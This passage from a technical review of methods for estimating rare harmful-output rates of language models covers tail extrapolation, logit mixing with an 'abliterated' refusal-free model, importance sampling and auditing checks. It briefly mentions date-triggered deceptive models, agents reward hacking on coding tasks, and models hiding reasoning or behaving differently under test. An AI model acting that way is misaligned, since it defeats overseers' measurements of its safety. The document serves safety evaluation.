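Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

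The line means that −ln p(c) for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query's p(c) is typically e⁻²⁰ among 100 queries and e⁻¹⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth, and shrinking it by a fifth at each further step gives a forecast of e⁻¹²·⁸ for 10,000 queries and e⁻¹⁰·²⁴, or about 36 in a million, for 100,000.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of curve. One of these, the Gumbel, has a straight tail on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the smooth trends that language models follow with longer training, so the choice is a plausible guess supported by how well it works.

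They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low.

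In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions, or a keyword within it, as a stand-in for the probability of harm. They could calculate this without sampling any answers. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the fixed sentence may be far rarer than a harmful answer.

A smaller test used 100 to 500 sampled answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how many contained the keyword anywhere. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. This problem was easier because the failures were common enough to count. Simply reporting the highest p(c) in the evaluation set would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

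The failure probability p is an average over queries, so it differs from the worst query's p(c). Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer, which is roughly np when that chance is small. For the fixed sentences, their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

#### Paraphrased requests

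With their steered proposals, Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of harm itself instead of relying on the stand-in. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each and estimated p(c) for each of the 7,725 resulting queries. Rewording alone could change the estimate greatly. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

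They then put a random 30% of the queries in an evaluation set and used it to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p(c) at or below τ, the predicted chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the results, but this hardly tests extrapolation. Angell and colleagues took F directly from the evaluation set and fitted no tail, so the formula assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one already seen. The set they made predictions for was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The two sets also overlapped in content. Each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests appeared in the evaluation set in some form.

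#### When the tail isn't straight

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a more demanding test of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. They trace the forecast error to noise in the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of query missing from the evaluation set.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third. Fitting the line to more scores reduces this noise but brings in more ordinary queries, where the curve may have a different slope. When Schwarzer and Niekum increased the number from 10 to 500 for one type of score, the average error grew almost sixfold.

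They tested eleven open models on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 prompts were typically too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size. These are worst cases, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest number Jones and colleagues used. With 5,000 prompts and a wider range of scores, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores.

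More data didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. For a score measuring how improbable a stored reply was under a model, the average forecast was 1.3 units too high with 1,000 prompts, 0.7 too low with 5,000, and 2.1 too low with 25,000. One unit is the typical rise in this score when queries become 2.7 times rarer.

The apparent shape of a tail can be an artefact. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found this with toxicity scores when estimating the tail index, which is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of whether the fitted curve matched them, so passing such a test does not rule out this error.

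The indices also depended on the score's scale. A score with a maximum of 1 cannot have a heavy tail, yet on the toxicity classifier's scale from 0 to 1, four models had indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, and refitted the curve further out, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail is straight, instead of changing the forecaster. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of about 57 to a factor of less than 2. The training also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so the forecast described a very different model. A gentler version changed the model much less and roughly halved the typical error on the toxic prompts, measured in orders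 of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so an evaluator would need other measurements to check the model's safety.

### Logit Path Extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, hold the prompt fixed and extrapolate from one model to another. Their target is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also use an "abliterated" copy, from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. At every token they mix the two models' logits:

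logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · abliterated

The model is the abliterated version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. In between, the logarithm of the compliance rate (how often the model complies with a harmful request) is roughly linear in α once the rate is below 50%.

A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose everything depends on one choice between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The abliterated model picks each half the time, and the original picks the harmful one about once in a million. Mixing the logits then makes the odds of harm exactly 10^(−6α), so the log-odds form a perfect straight line. At α = 0.5 the odds are 1 to 1,000. (Mixing the probabilities equally, as Angell and colleagues do, would give a 25% chance of harm.)

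The logarithm of the rate differs slightly from the log-odds, and the difference affects the extrapolation. In this example, a line fitted to the logarithms of the exact rates at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.30, where the rate is 1.6%, has a slope 11% too shallow. At α = 1 it predicts a rate of 2.9 in a million instead of one in a million. The rates are exact, so this error does not come from sampling noise, and fitting the log-odds instead would remove it. Real answers involve many choices, and a model can begin to comply and then refuse, so neither the logarithm of the rate nor the log-odds has to follow a line exactly.

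The tester starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half comply. The tester then raises α back towards 1, which is the original model, drawing between 13 and 100 answers at each step, and stops when none comply. To predict the original model's compliance rate, the tester fits a line to the logarithms of the non-zero rates and extends it to α = 1.

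With 13 answers per step, the lowest non-zero rate the tester can observe is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The line is then fitted to rates that span less than one order of magnitude, and it must be extended by almost four to reach one in 100,000. With 100 answers, the rates span at most 1.7 orders of magnitude and the line must be extended by three. Stopping at the first zero also tilts the line upwards. At a true rate of 0.3%, for example, a set of 100 answers usually contains no failures and is left out of the fit. If it contains one failure, it enters the fit as 1%.

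*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs (2026)* needs only one point. It uses the token probabilities to compute how fast each sampled answer's log-probability changes with the mixing weight. Averaging these rates over the failures gives the slope of the log failure rate at that point. The method then extends the tangent line to the original model, which assumes that the slope stays representative along the whole path.

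#### What the 30-fold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method matches direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. They started with 200 harmful prompts and kept those on which the original model never complied in 100 answers. They split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 answers. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it predicts a higher compliance rate for a random prompt on which the model did comply than for a random prompt on which it never did. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

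This tests ranking, not the accuracy of the probabilities. The score would be the same if every prediction were 1,000 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot the fitted lines for individual prompts but give no average error for the predicted rates. The true rates in the two groups also overlap near the boundary, since a prompt with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 100,000 answers.

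The method also ranked prompts better than importance sampling did. That comparison used the abliterated model as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights even, so a tuned proposal might have done better.

### A failure with a different cause

A trend in common failures is informative only about rare failures that share its cause. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare catastrophic failures, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its answers to ordinary queries could be harmless and show no upward trend in the tail. Removing refusals might not affect the deceptive behaviour, because it is triggered by the date rather than by a harmful request.

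Two causes of failure can also be present together. Suppose refusals fail less and less often along the path from the abliterated model to the original, and the last measurable rate is 1%. Extrapolating this trend predicts one failure in 100 million for the original. Now suppose a second fault, unrelated to refusals, adds one failure in 100,000 at every point on the path. The original's true failure rate is then about 1,000 times the forecast, but at the last measured point the fault only raises the rate from 1% to 1.001%. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 100 million answers. Sampling 300,000 answers directly from the original model would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

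Schwarzer and Niekum describe the same problem for forecasts across queries. No forecaster can predict scores on a rare kind of prompt if scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare kind.

### Bounds, estimates and comparisons from a trend

Extrapolation is best suited to roughly estimating the rate of one known kind of failure. An honest estimate includes the range of rates measured, how far beyond that range it extrapolates and the curve assumed, and it allows for an error of an order of magnitude or more. Developers can use it to decide which failures deserve a larger direct test.

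Extrapolating from common failures doesn't support an upper bound on a rare failure's rate, since 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A safety margin based on past forecast errors would be valid only if the new failure's curve resembled those of the earlier failures, and it would not cover a failure with a different cause.

Evidence that extrapolation can support comparisons is mixed. Pernice and Aranguri's results support using it to rank prompts for one model. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find the most dangerous query for a given budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been correct 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

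Comparing the failure rates of an old model and a new one is harder, because each model has its own curve. If both curves bend the same way, much of the error cancels in the ratio of the two rates. But if the two slopes are off by 10% in opposite directions over four orders of magnitude, the ratio is wrong by a factor of 6.3.

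## Auditing a reported estimate

People who have to act on a published failure rate usually cannot repeat the study, but they can often tell from the reported numbers how precise a single run was and what the rarest event is on which anyone has verified the method. They usually cannot tell whether the estimator missed one of the ways the AI can fail, because the usual diagnostics are computed from the same samples as the estimate.

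### What the error column measures

The "relative error" that Liu and colleagues report for the toxic-story prompt is relative bias, calculated from the average of 40 runs. A developer will usually do only one run, so relative error in the usual sense is more useful. A reader can calculate it from the "±" figure after each average.

The ± is the standard deviation of one run, not the standard error of the average, which would be smaller by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. The column for each method's gain over direct sampling lets a reader check this. The gain is p(1 − p) divided by the product of the sample size and the variance of one run. Each run used 14,336 samples, the reference p is 1.24 in 100,000, and the best method has a ± of 2.00 in 100,000. If the ± is the standard deviation of one run, the gain is 2.16, as the paper reports.

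| Method | Printed "relative error" | Relative error of one run | Gap between average and reference, in standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best version | 4.2% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 752 |
| Weighted Ensemble, version with the smallest printed error | 1.0% | 1.7 | 0.03 | 751 |
| Weighted Ensemble, sorted early on by the latest token's activations | 4.3% | 2.4 | 0.1 | 764 |
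| Direct sampling (calculated) | – | 2.4 | – | – |
| Steered proposal | 34.7% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 747 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 10.5% | 3.5 | 0.2 | 732 |
| Weighted Ensemble, sorted by toxicity only | 49.7% | 3.9 | 0.8 | 751 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 72.8% | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4,085 |

On average, 14,336 samples contain 0.18 failures, so direct sampling has a relative error of 1/√0.18 = 2.4, or 240%. Both rival methods are therefore less precise on this prompt than direct sampling with the same number of samples. Even the best version of Weighted Ensemble has a relative error of 160%, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of p.

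Every average lies within one standard error of the reference value, so none of the printed errors is evidence of bias. The errors are also a poor way to rank the methods, because they make twisted sequential Monte Carlo look three times as accurate as the steered proposal even though its single runs vary more. Showing that the best version's bias is below 10% would take about 1,000 runs. It would also take a reference value based on about 400 failures instead of 13, which would require 32 million direct samples.

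The gain of 2.16 is uncertain too. Its 95% interval would run from 1.3 to 3.2 if the 40 estimates followed a bell curve. The real interval is probably wider, because estimates that are never negative and have a standard deviation larger than their mean can't follow a bell curve.

An auditor can also check whether reported percentages fit the number of runs. With 40 runs, the share that return zero must be a multiple of 2.5%, but the shares for the versions of Weighted Ensemble were 2.9%, 5.9%, 8.8% and 91.2%, which fit 34 runs. The competing methods' shares, 10.9% and 12.5%, fit 64. With those numbers of runs, every average is still within one standard error of the reference. A low share of zeros doesn't make a method accurate. Direct sampling would return zero in 84% of runs of this size, yet it is more precise than twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which returned zero in 12.5%.

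A bad estimator can show a large gain over direct sampling when the gain is measured by relative mean squared error. Yang and colleagues show this with the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about one in 10 billion. Their estimates for it were widely scattered and mostly too low, the worst of all the tokens they plotted, but it showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. With 1,000 draws, direct sampling has a relative mean squared error of 10 million at that probability, so an estimator that always returns a value far below the true probability appears to be 10 million times better.

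### How far the verification reaches

Agreement with known probabilities is evidence about events of similar rarity. The published estimate is sometimes far rarer than anything in the comparison.

For one request, which asks how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 5 in a trillion. They base the estimate on at most 1,000 answers from a steered proposal. To check their method, they drew 10,000 direct samples per request. If none of the samples for this request is harmful, those samples rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times the estimate.

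The graph comparing the two methods leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For Phi-4, this removes about 228 of the 313 requests, and the direct estimate for each remaining request is at least 1 in 10,000. The graph also shows any estimate below 1 in a million as 1 in a million, so estimates of 5 in a trillion and 9 in 10 million would appear in the same place.

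Leaving out requests that produced no harmful answers in direct sampling can hide errors. Suppose importance sampling gives a rate of 1 in 100 for a request, and 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful answer. The estimate is clearly wrong, but the request doesn't appear in the graph. The remaining requests are also a biased sample. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and if it does, its direct estimate is at least ten times the true rate.

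The estimate of 5 in a trillion could still be right, but by itself it supports only a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, the rate is above one in 4 trillion with 95% confidence. If the direct samples contained no harmful answer, they give the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is nine orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

A small change of wording matters far more than the accuracy of this number. When another model rephrased the request as a question about ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate rose 300 million-fold, to 1.5 in 1,000. This was the highest estimate from 25 rewordings, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, direct sampling confirms that wording has a large effect. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the requests as originally worded and to 31% in their worst rewording. If the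 estimate for the rewording is right and users choose equally among the 26 wordings, the average rate is at least 5.8 in 100,000, and it would hardly change if the original wording never produced harm.

### Why the draws cannot reveal a missed region

Suppose half of a model's harmful answers comply at once, and the other half refuse first and then comply. A tester builds a proposal that produces a harmful answer half the time, but only one in a million of those answers begins with a refusal.

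A test of 2,000 draws yields about 1,000 harmful answers, and 99.9% of such tests contain none that begin with a refusal. In those tests, all the harmful answers comply at once and have the same importance weight. The observed effective sample size is therefore 100% of the failures and the observed relative error is about 2%, but the estimate is only half of p. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, one harmful answer begins with a refusal and has a weight a million times larger than the others. The estimate jumps to about 500 times p, and the effective sample size falls to 1.

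The true effective sample size is the number of failures divided by 250,000. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews how this quantity relates to χ², which measures how uneven the weights are, and how χ² determines the sample size that importance sampling needs. Here, though, almost all of χ² comes from weights that are absent from nearly every test.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a small artificial example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches miss the other side, and their estimates of χ² are far below the true value. Estimates of the reverse relative entropy, which averages over the failures that the proposal produces, cluster near the correct value. That makes it a steadier guide for training a proposal, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find the missing failures. The reverse relative entropy is

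ln p − ln r − (average of ln w)

where r is the share of the proposal's draws that are failures and w is the importance weight of a failure. Calculating it requires p. In the example with the two kinds of harmful answer, its true value is ln 2, or 0.69. A tester who substitutes the estimate, which is half of p, gets zero, the value for a perfect proposal.

The weights of all the draws, including harmless ones, should in theory average 1. An average far below 1 suggests that the proposal has missed much of the original model's ordinary behaviour. But this check is unlikely to reveal a missed rare failure, because missing one that happens once in a million uses lowers the average by only one millionth.

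The toxic-story results show that effective sample size can be a poor guide to accuracy. Weighted Ensemble with random bins is the least precise method in the table but has by far the largest effective sample size, 4,085. The other methods have nearly equal effective sample sizes, but their relative errors range from 1.6 to 3.9. Liu and colleagues describe effective sample size as the effective number of weighted failures. But only 0.1% of samples with random bins were failures, or about 14 per run, so 4,085 cannot be a count of failures alone.

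In another of their experiments, the sampler appears to have missed a region of failures. Direct sampling, with 10,000 samples, put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to requests involving hate and harassment at 3.8%. Five runs of twisted sequential Monte Carlo averaged 0.79%, with a spread of 0.42 percentage points. The shortfall is about seven times the spread, although the method is unbiased in theory. A difference in set-up could also explain the shortfall. Either way, someone who saw only the five runs would have had no reason to suspect a rate of 3.8%.

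Large fluctuations can also make an accurate estimate look unreliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, describe how the computer scientist Donald Knuth used importance sampling to estimate the number of paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves. He noticed huge fluctuations, but an exact count later showed that his estimate, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, was surprisingly accurate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the typical error is moderate.

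### How large the sample has to be

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a theorem that ties the required sample to the distance between the proposal and the failures. Let ρ(x) be the importance weight of a failure x divided by p. Let D be the average of ln ρ(x) over failures in their natural proportions, which is the relative entropy used earlier to judge imperfect proposals. With e^(D + t) draws, for any t of at least zero, the average of |p̂/p − 1| is at most

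e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ρ > D + t/2)

With only e^(D − t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even (1 − δ)p is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln ρ ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Both probabilities refer to failures in their natural proportions. If ln ρ is close to D for nearly all failures, these probabilities are small. A sample much larger than e^D then gives an accurate estimate, and a much smaller sample nearly always gives too low an estimate. The bounds are loose, since reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times e^D draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible bounds.

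(One of their examples makes importance sampling look hopeless because of an arithmetical slip. They consider at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, simulated with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and give p as about 7 in 10⁴⁶ and e^D as 1.7 × 10²⁸. By direct calculation, p is 1.5 in 10¹⁷ and e^D is about 5.)

When ln ρ varies widely, e^D can be a poor guide to the number of draws a test needs. In the example with two kinds of harmful answer, ρ is 1 for answers that comply at once and a million for those that refuse first. e^D is then 1,000, yet a test of 2,000 draws nearly always misses the answers that refuse first, which make up half of p.

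Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, along a sequence of problems such as one in which p tends to zero, p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if ρ(x)/n tends to zero for failures x sampled in their natural proportions. Here n is the number of draws. The required n therefore depends on how large ρ is for nearly all failures, which its average logarithm doesn't determine. In the example, n has to be much larger than a million.

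They also prove that r is at least e^(−D), so e^D is at least 1/r. The observed share of failures therefore gives a lower bound on e^D but no upper bound. If half of a proposal's draws are failures, e^D is at least 2 but could be as large as 2 trillion.

### Testing the proposal on real failures

The condition found by Beh and colleagues suggests a check that doesn't depend on the proposal's own draws. The auditor takes failures that the original model produced in ordinary use, calculates the importance weight w of each, and compares it with n·p̂. The ratio

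w/(n·p̂)

is the fraction by which one more draw like that failure would raise the estimate. It should be small for every real failure. In the example with 2,000 draws, the ratio is 0.001 for an answer that complies at once and 1,000 for one that refuses first, so a single real failure of the second kind exposes the problem.

For the Phi-4 estimate of 5 in a trillion, n·p̂ is at most 5 in a billion. At a limit of 10%, a harmful answer passes only if the steered proposal is at least 2 billion times as likely as Phi-4 to produce it. A proposal could reach that ratio for answers that begin by complying, but it would have to reach it for nearly every harmful answer Phi-4 might give.

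The strength of the check depends on the number of real failures. If ten independent failures all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of failures would not pass. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 failures, all of which pass. Collecting ten failures by direct sampling would take about 10 million draws if p is one in a million, and those draws would already give an estimate with a relative error of 32%. The check is therefore most valuable when failures come from users' reports, where nobody knows how many uses produced them. However, reported failures may not be representative, because users and monitors notice some kinds more easily than others. The auditor also has to exclude any failure used to build the proposal.

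### Other checks and their limits

A second proposal, built from different examples or by a different method, can supply failures for the same test. If the second proposal produces a harmful answer that has a very large weight under the first, the first samples that kind of answer too rarely. The tester can then draw equally from both proposals and calculate each answer's weight from the average of its two probabilities. This weight is at most twice the smaller of the answer's weights under the separate proposals. The comparison won't reveal a kind of failure that both proposals sample too rarely, which could happen if both were built by suppressing refusals.

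When two proposals disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which estimate to believe. A missed region makes an estimate too low, which is a reason to favor the higher one, but the higher one is not always more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared four methods. In the hate and harassment test, the estimates ranged from 0.79% to 3.2%, and the highest was closest to the direct rate of 3.8%. For requests about illegal goods, they ranged from zero to 0.57%, and the highest was furthest from the direct rate of 0.25%.

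If the original model writes a randomly chosen share of the answers from start to finish, this limits how large the importance weights can get, but the mixture is still unlikely to find a neglected failure. If the share is a tenth, a test of 10,000 draws contains about 1,000 from the original model. If none of those 1,000 shows an unexpected kind of failure, they rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000 for such failures.

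A planted failure tests whether the method can find something the tester didn't expect. Someone else trains a copy of the model to fail in an unusual way at a known rate, for instance by complying in another language, and the tester estimates the total failure rate without being told what was planted. If the method finds ten out of ten such plants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of plants made in the same way, but real failures may be harder to find than the ones people think of planting.

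The word events that Yang and colleagues use also have known probabilities, but in the main tests the training score specifies the word to look for. In a small test where the score didn't match the event, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and applied it to events that also accepted other words or required additional ones. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and grew as the event accepted or required more words.

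Repeating the whole procedure, including training, can reveal a proposal that was good or bad by luck, but not a region that every run misses. In Yang and colleagues' trial of path sampling, for example, every chain of rewritten responses missed the three rarest words. Chains that all miss the same region agree with one another, so, as Yang and colleagues warn, they can still pass the Gelman–Rubin test, a standard check that compares the differences between chains with the variation within each one.

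Direct sampling can verify a proposal at a level where failures are less rare. Liu and colleagues in effect did this when they tuned two proposal-based methods to a toxicity threshold of 5 and reused the samples for lower thresholds.

| Toxicity threshold | Direct estimate of p, per 100,000 | Error of steered proposal | Error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 3% too high | 8% too high |
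| 4.5 | 6.6 | 20% too low | 16% too low |
| 4 | 12.2 | 36% too low | 37% too low |
| 3 | 28.9 | 58% too low | 61% too low |

At the lowest threshold, the direct estimate is based on about 300 failures and has a relative error of 6%, so noise in that estimate can't explain the shortfall. Both methods had undersampled the milder failures. Weighted Ensemble, which always samples from the original model, stayed within 15% at every threshold.

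An estimate for the stricter event may still be accurate if it fails this kind of check, since both methods were close to the direct estimate at a threshold of 5. Passing doesn't guarantee accuracy, because severe failures may arise differently. The check shows what happens when someone widens the definition of failure after the test. In that case, an auditor should ask for a new proposal, or at least a new comparison with direct sampling.

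### A checklist for the auditor

1. Find out what each error figure measures and how many runs it comes from, then calculate the relative error of a single run.
2. Count the failures behind every reference value, however many digits the paper prints.
3. Find the rarest event whose probability someone measured independently, and treat any rarer estimate as unverified.
4. Look for cases that the comparison leaves out, especially zeros, and for estimates that a graph raises to a minimum value.
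5. Ask for the importance weights of real failures that played no part in building the proposal. If any one of them would raise the estimate by more than 10%, the test needs more draws or a better proposal.
6. Ask for an estimate from a second proposal, and check whether the two share examples or a method of construction.
7. Ask for the results of every run, including failed training runs, and for every planted failure, including those the tester missed.
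8. Set the upper bound from direct sampling beside the estimate. That bound covers the kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, provided the judge recognises them.

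## From the measured probability to the deployed system

An estimate can pass every item on that checklist and still be far from the failure rate that users encounter. An audit checks how well an estimator has recovered the rate at which a particular judge flags outputs drawn from a particular reference distribution. But judges make mistakes, and real users and attackers send inputs that the test did not contain. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Drawing more samples or using a better proposal distribution will not remove these errors.

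### Errors by the judge

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The sensitivity s is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true failure probability is p, the judge flags a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

of all outputs. Suppose p is one in a million and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Then q is 101 in a million, about 100 times p. If the judge misses 40% of failures, q falls only to 100.6 in a million, so the false alarms hide the misses. With no false alarms, the same judge would give 0.6 in a million, which is too low.

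Solving for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Correcting for the judge's errors works well for common failures. If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 10% of outputs, the corrected failure rate is 11.4%.

The correction becomes unreliable when p is far below f, because it subtracts two numbers that are each about 100 times larger than the answer. Suppose the tester measures f by having people check 100,000 harmless outputs, of which the judge wrongly flags about ten. The uncertainty in f is then about 32 in a million, but the tester is trying to detect a difference of one in a million. Even with a million test outputs, the corrected estimate will be negative nearly half the time.

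To estimate p with a relative error of r, the number of harmless outputs that people have to check is about

f/(rp)²

For a relative error of 10%, that is 10 billion. The test also needs about 10 billion draws, compared with 100 million for a perfect judge, because the false alarms add noise to q. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating s and f separately. The tester has people check a random sample of outputs, then adds the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's to the judge's overall rate. Most disagreements in the sample are still false alarms, so for a failure this rare the sample has to be just as large.

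Having people check only the outputs that the judge flags takes much less work. A million outputs will produce about 101 flags, which one person can read. If that person makes no mistakes, this removes every false alarm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a similar two-stage check to count how often AI agents cheated on programming tasks. A simple detector flagged suspicious code, and language models then read it without knowing which experimental condition it came from. In the first experiment, 78% of the detector's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the detector, 99.4% to 100% were correct in each of the next six experiments.

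If 99.4% of a detector's flags are correct when cheating is common, nearly all of them can still be wrong when it is rare. If 10% of submissions were cheats and the detector caught them all, it would falsely flag about 7 in 10,000 honest submissions. With the same detector and a failure that happens once in a million uses, only about one flag in 670 would be correct.

Missed failures are harder to measure than false alarms. Vaid's readers also checked a random 10% of the submissions that the detector had not flagged. This works well when cheating is common, but if p is one in a million and the judge misses 40% of failures, someone would have to read about 2.5 million unflagged outputs to find one miss. It is more practical to test the judge on known failures. If it flags 59 out of 59, its sensitivity for failures like those is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. This test does not cover failures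 that nobody has recognised. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection, and a tester can only assume a value for the judge's sensitivity to such behaviour.

Some judges also rely on evidence, such as a model's written reasoning, that the model may stop producing. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, in which a model hides its uncertainty from the user, the error roughly tripled.

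Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so their comparison shows whether they predicted q, not whether the judge was accurate. A judge with a false alarm rate of 4.6 in 100,000 would give their figure for extremism even if none of the responses were unsafe, and the forecast could still be accurate. Reading the flagged responses by hand would show whether they were false alarms.

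False alarms affect importance sampling differently. Suppose p is one in a million and half of the proposal's draws are failures, each with a weight of about 2 in a million. The harmless draws represent nearly all of the original distribution, so their weights average about 2. In a test of 1,000 draws, a judge with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of flagging a harmless draw. If it flags none, the estimate is close to p, which is better than direct sampling with the same judge would achieve. But a single false alarm raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. This error is easy to find because the false alarm's weight is a million times that of a real failure, so a tester should read the flagged draws with the largest weights before publishing the estimate.

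### When the definition of failure changes

Developers sometimes revise their safety rules after a test has finished, as they learn about new risks, and may then want to apply the new definition of failure to the old outputs. Liu and colleagues show why this can fail with importance sampling. The ideal proposal distribution for a failure produces only that failure. If the developer widens the definition, the newly included outputs have zero probability under this proposal, so the estimate is still the probability of the old event.

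In the rhinoceros story, the two real proposals gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest toxicity threshold. An ideal proposal for the original threshold would have given an estimate 85% too low. The real proposals did better because they were less concentrated on the original failure. A proposal that is excellent for one definition of failure can therefore be especially poor for a wider one.

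Weighted Ensemble's samples remain valid under any definition of failure, because they come from the original model. At the lowest threshold, three versions guided by the model's internal activations were within about 2% of the direct estimate, and a version guided only by toxicity was 14% above it. The direct estimate is noisy, so the closest agreement is partly luck. The new estimates are unbiased but may be imprecise, because few samples will contain the newly included failures if those failures come from openings that the algorithm rarely copied.

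Narrowing the definition of failure is safer than widening it. Every output that counts under the narrower definition also counted under the old one, so a proposal that covered the old failures well will usually produce some of the remaining ones. A tester who expects the definition to change should therefore build the proposal for the widest definition anyone is likely to adopt, and store every output with its weight.

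Direct samples can also be reused under a new definition of failure, as long as the outputs were kept. If a developer has stored 3 million outputs and none of them counts as a failure under the new definition, the 95% upper bound is still one in a million. A developer who has kept only the old verdicts has to run a new test to measure the effect of the new definition.

Comparisons between companies also have this problem, because each company sets its own rules for permissible content. When Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, they dropped OpenAI's categories and asked one of OpenAI's models to flag anything it considered misaligned. All 15 models therefore had the same judge, but the failure had no written definition. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model reversed only five of the 105 pairwise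 rankings, but this is weak evidence against bias because both judges come from the same company.

### A different population

The failure probability is a weighted average over inputs:

p = Σ π(c)·p(c)

Here π(c) is how often input c occurs and p(c) is the chance that it leads to a failure. A test measures the average of p(c) weighted by the input frequencies in the reference distribution, but the failure rate users experience depends on how often each input occurs in their own use.

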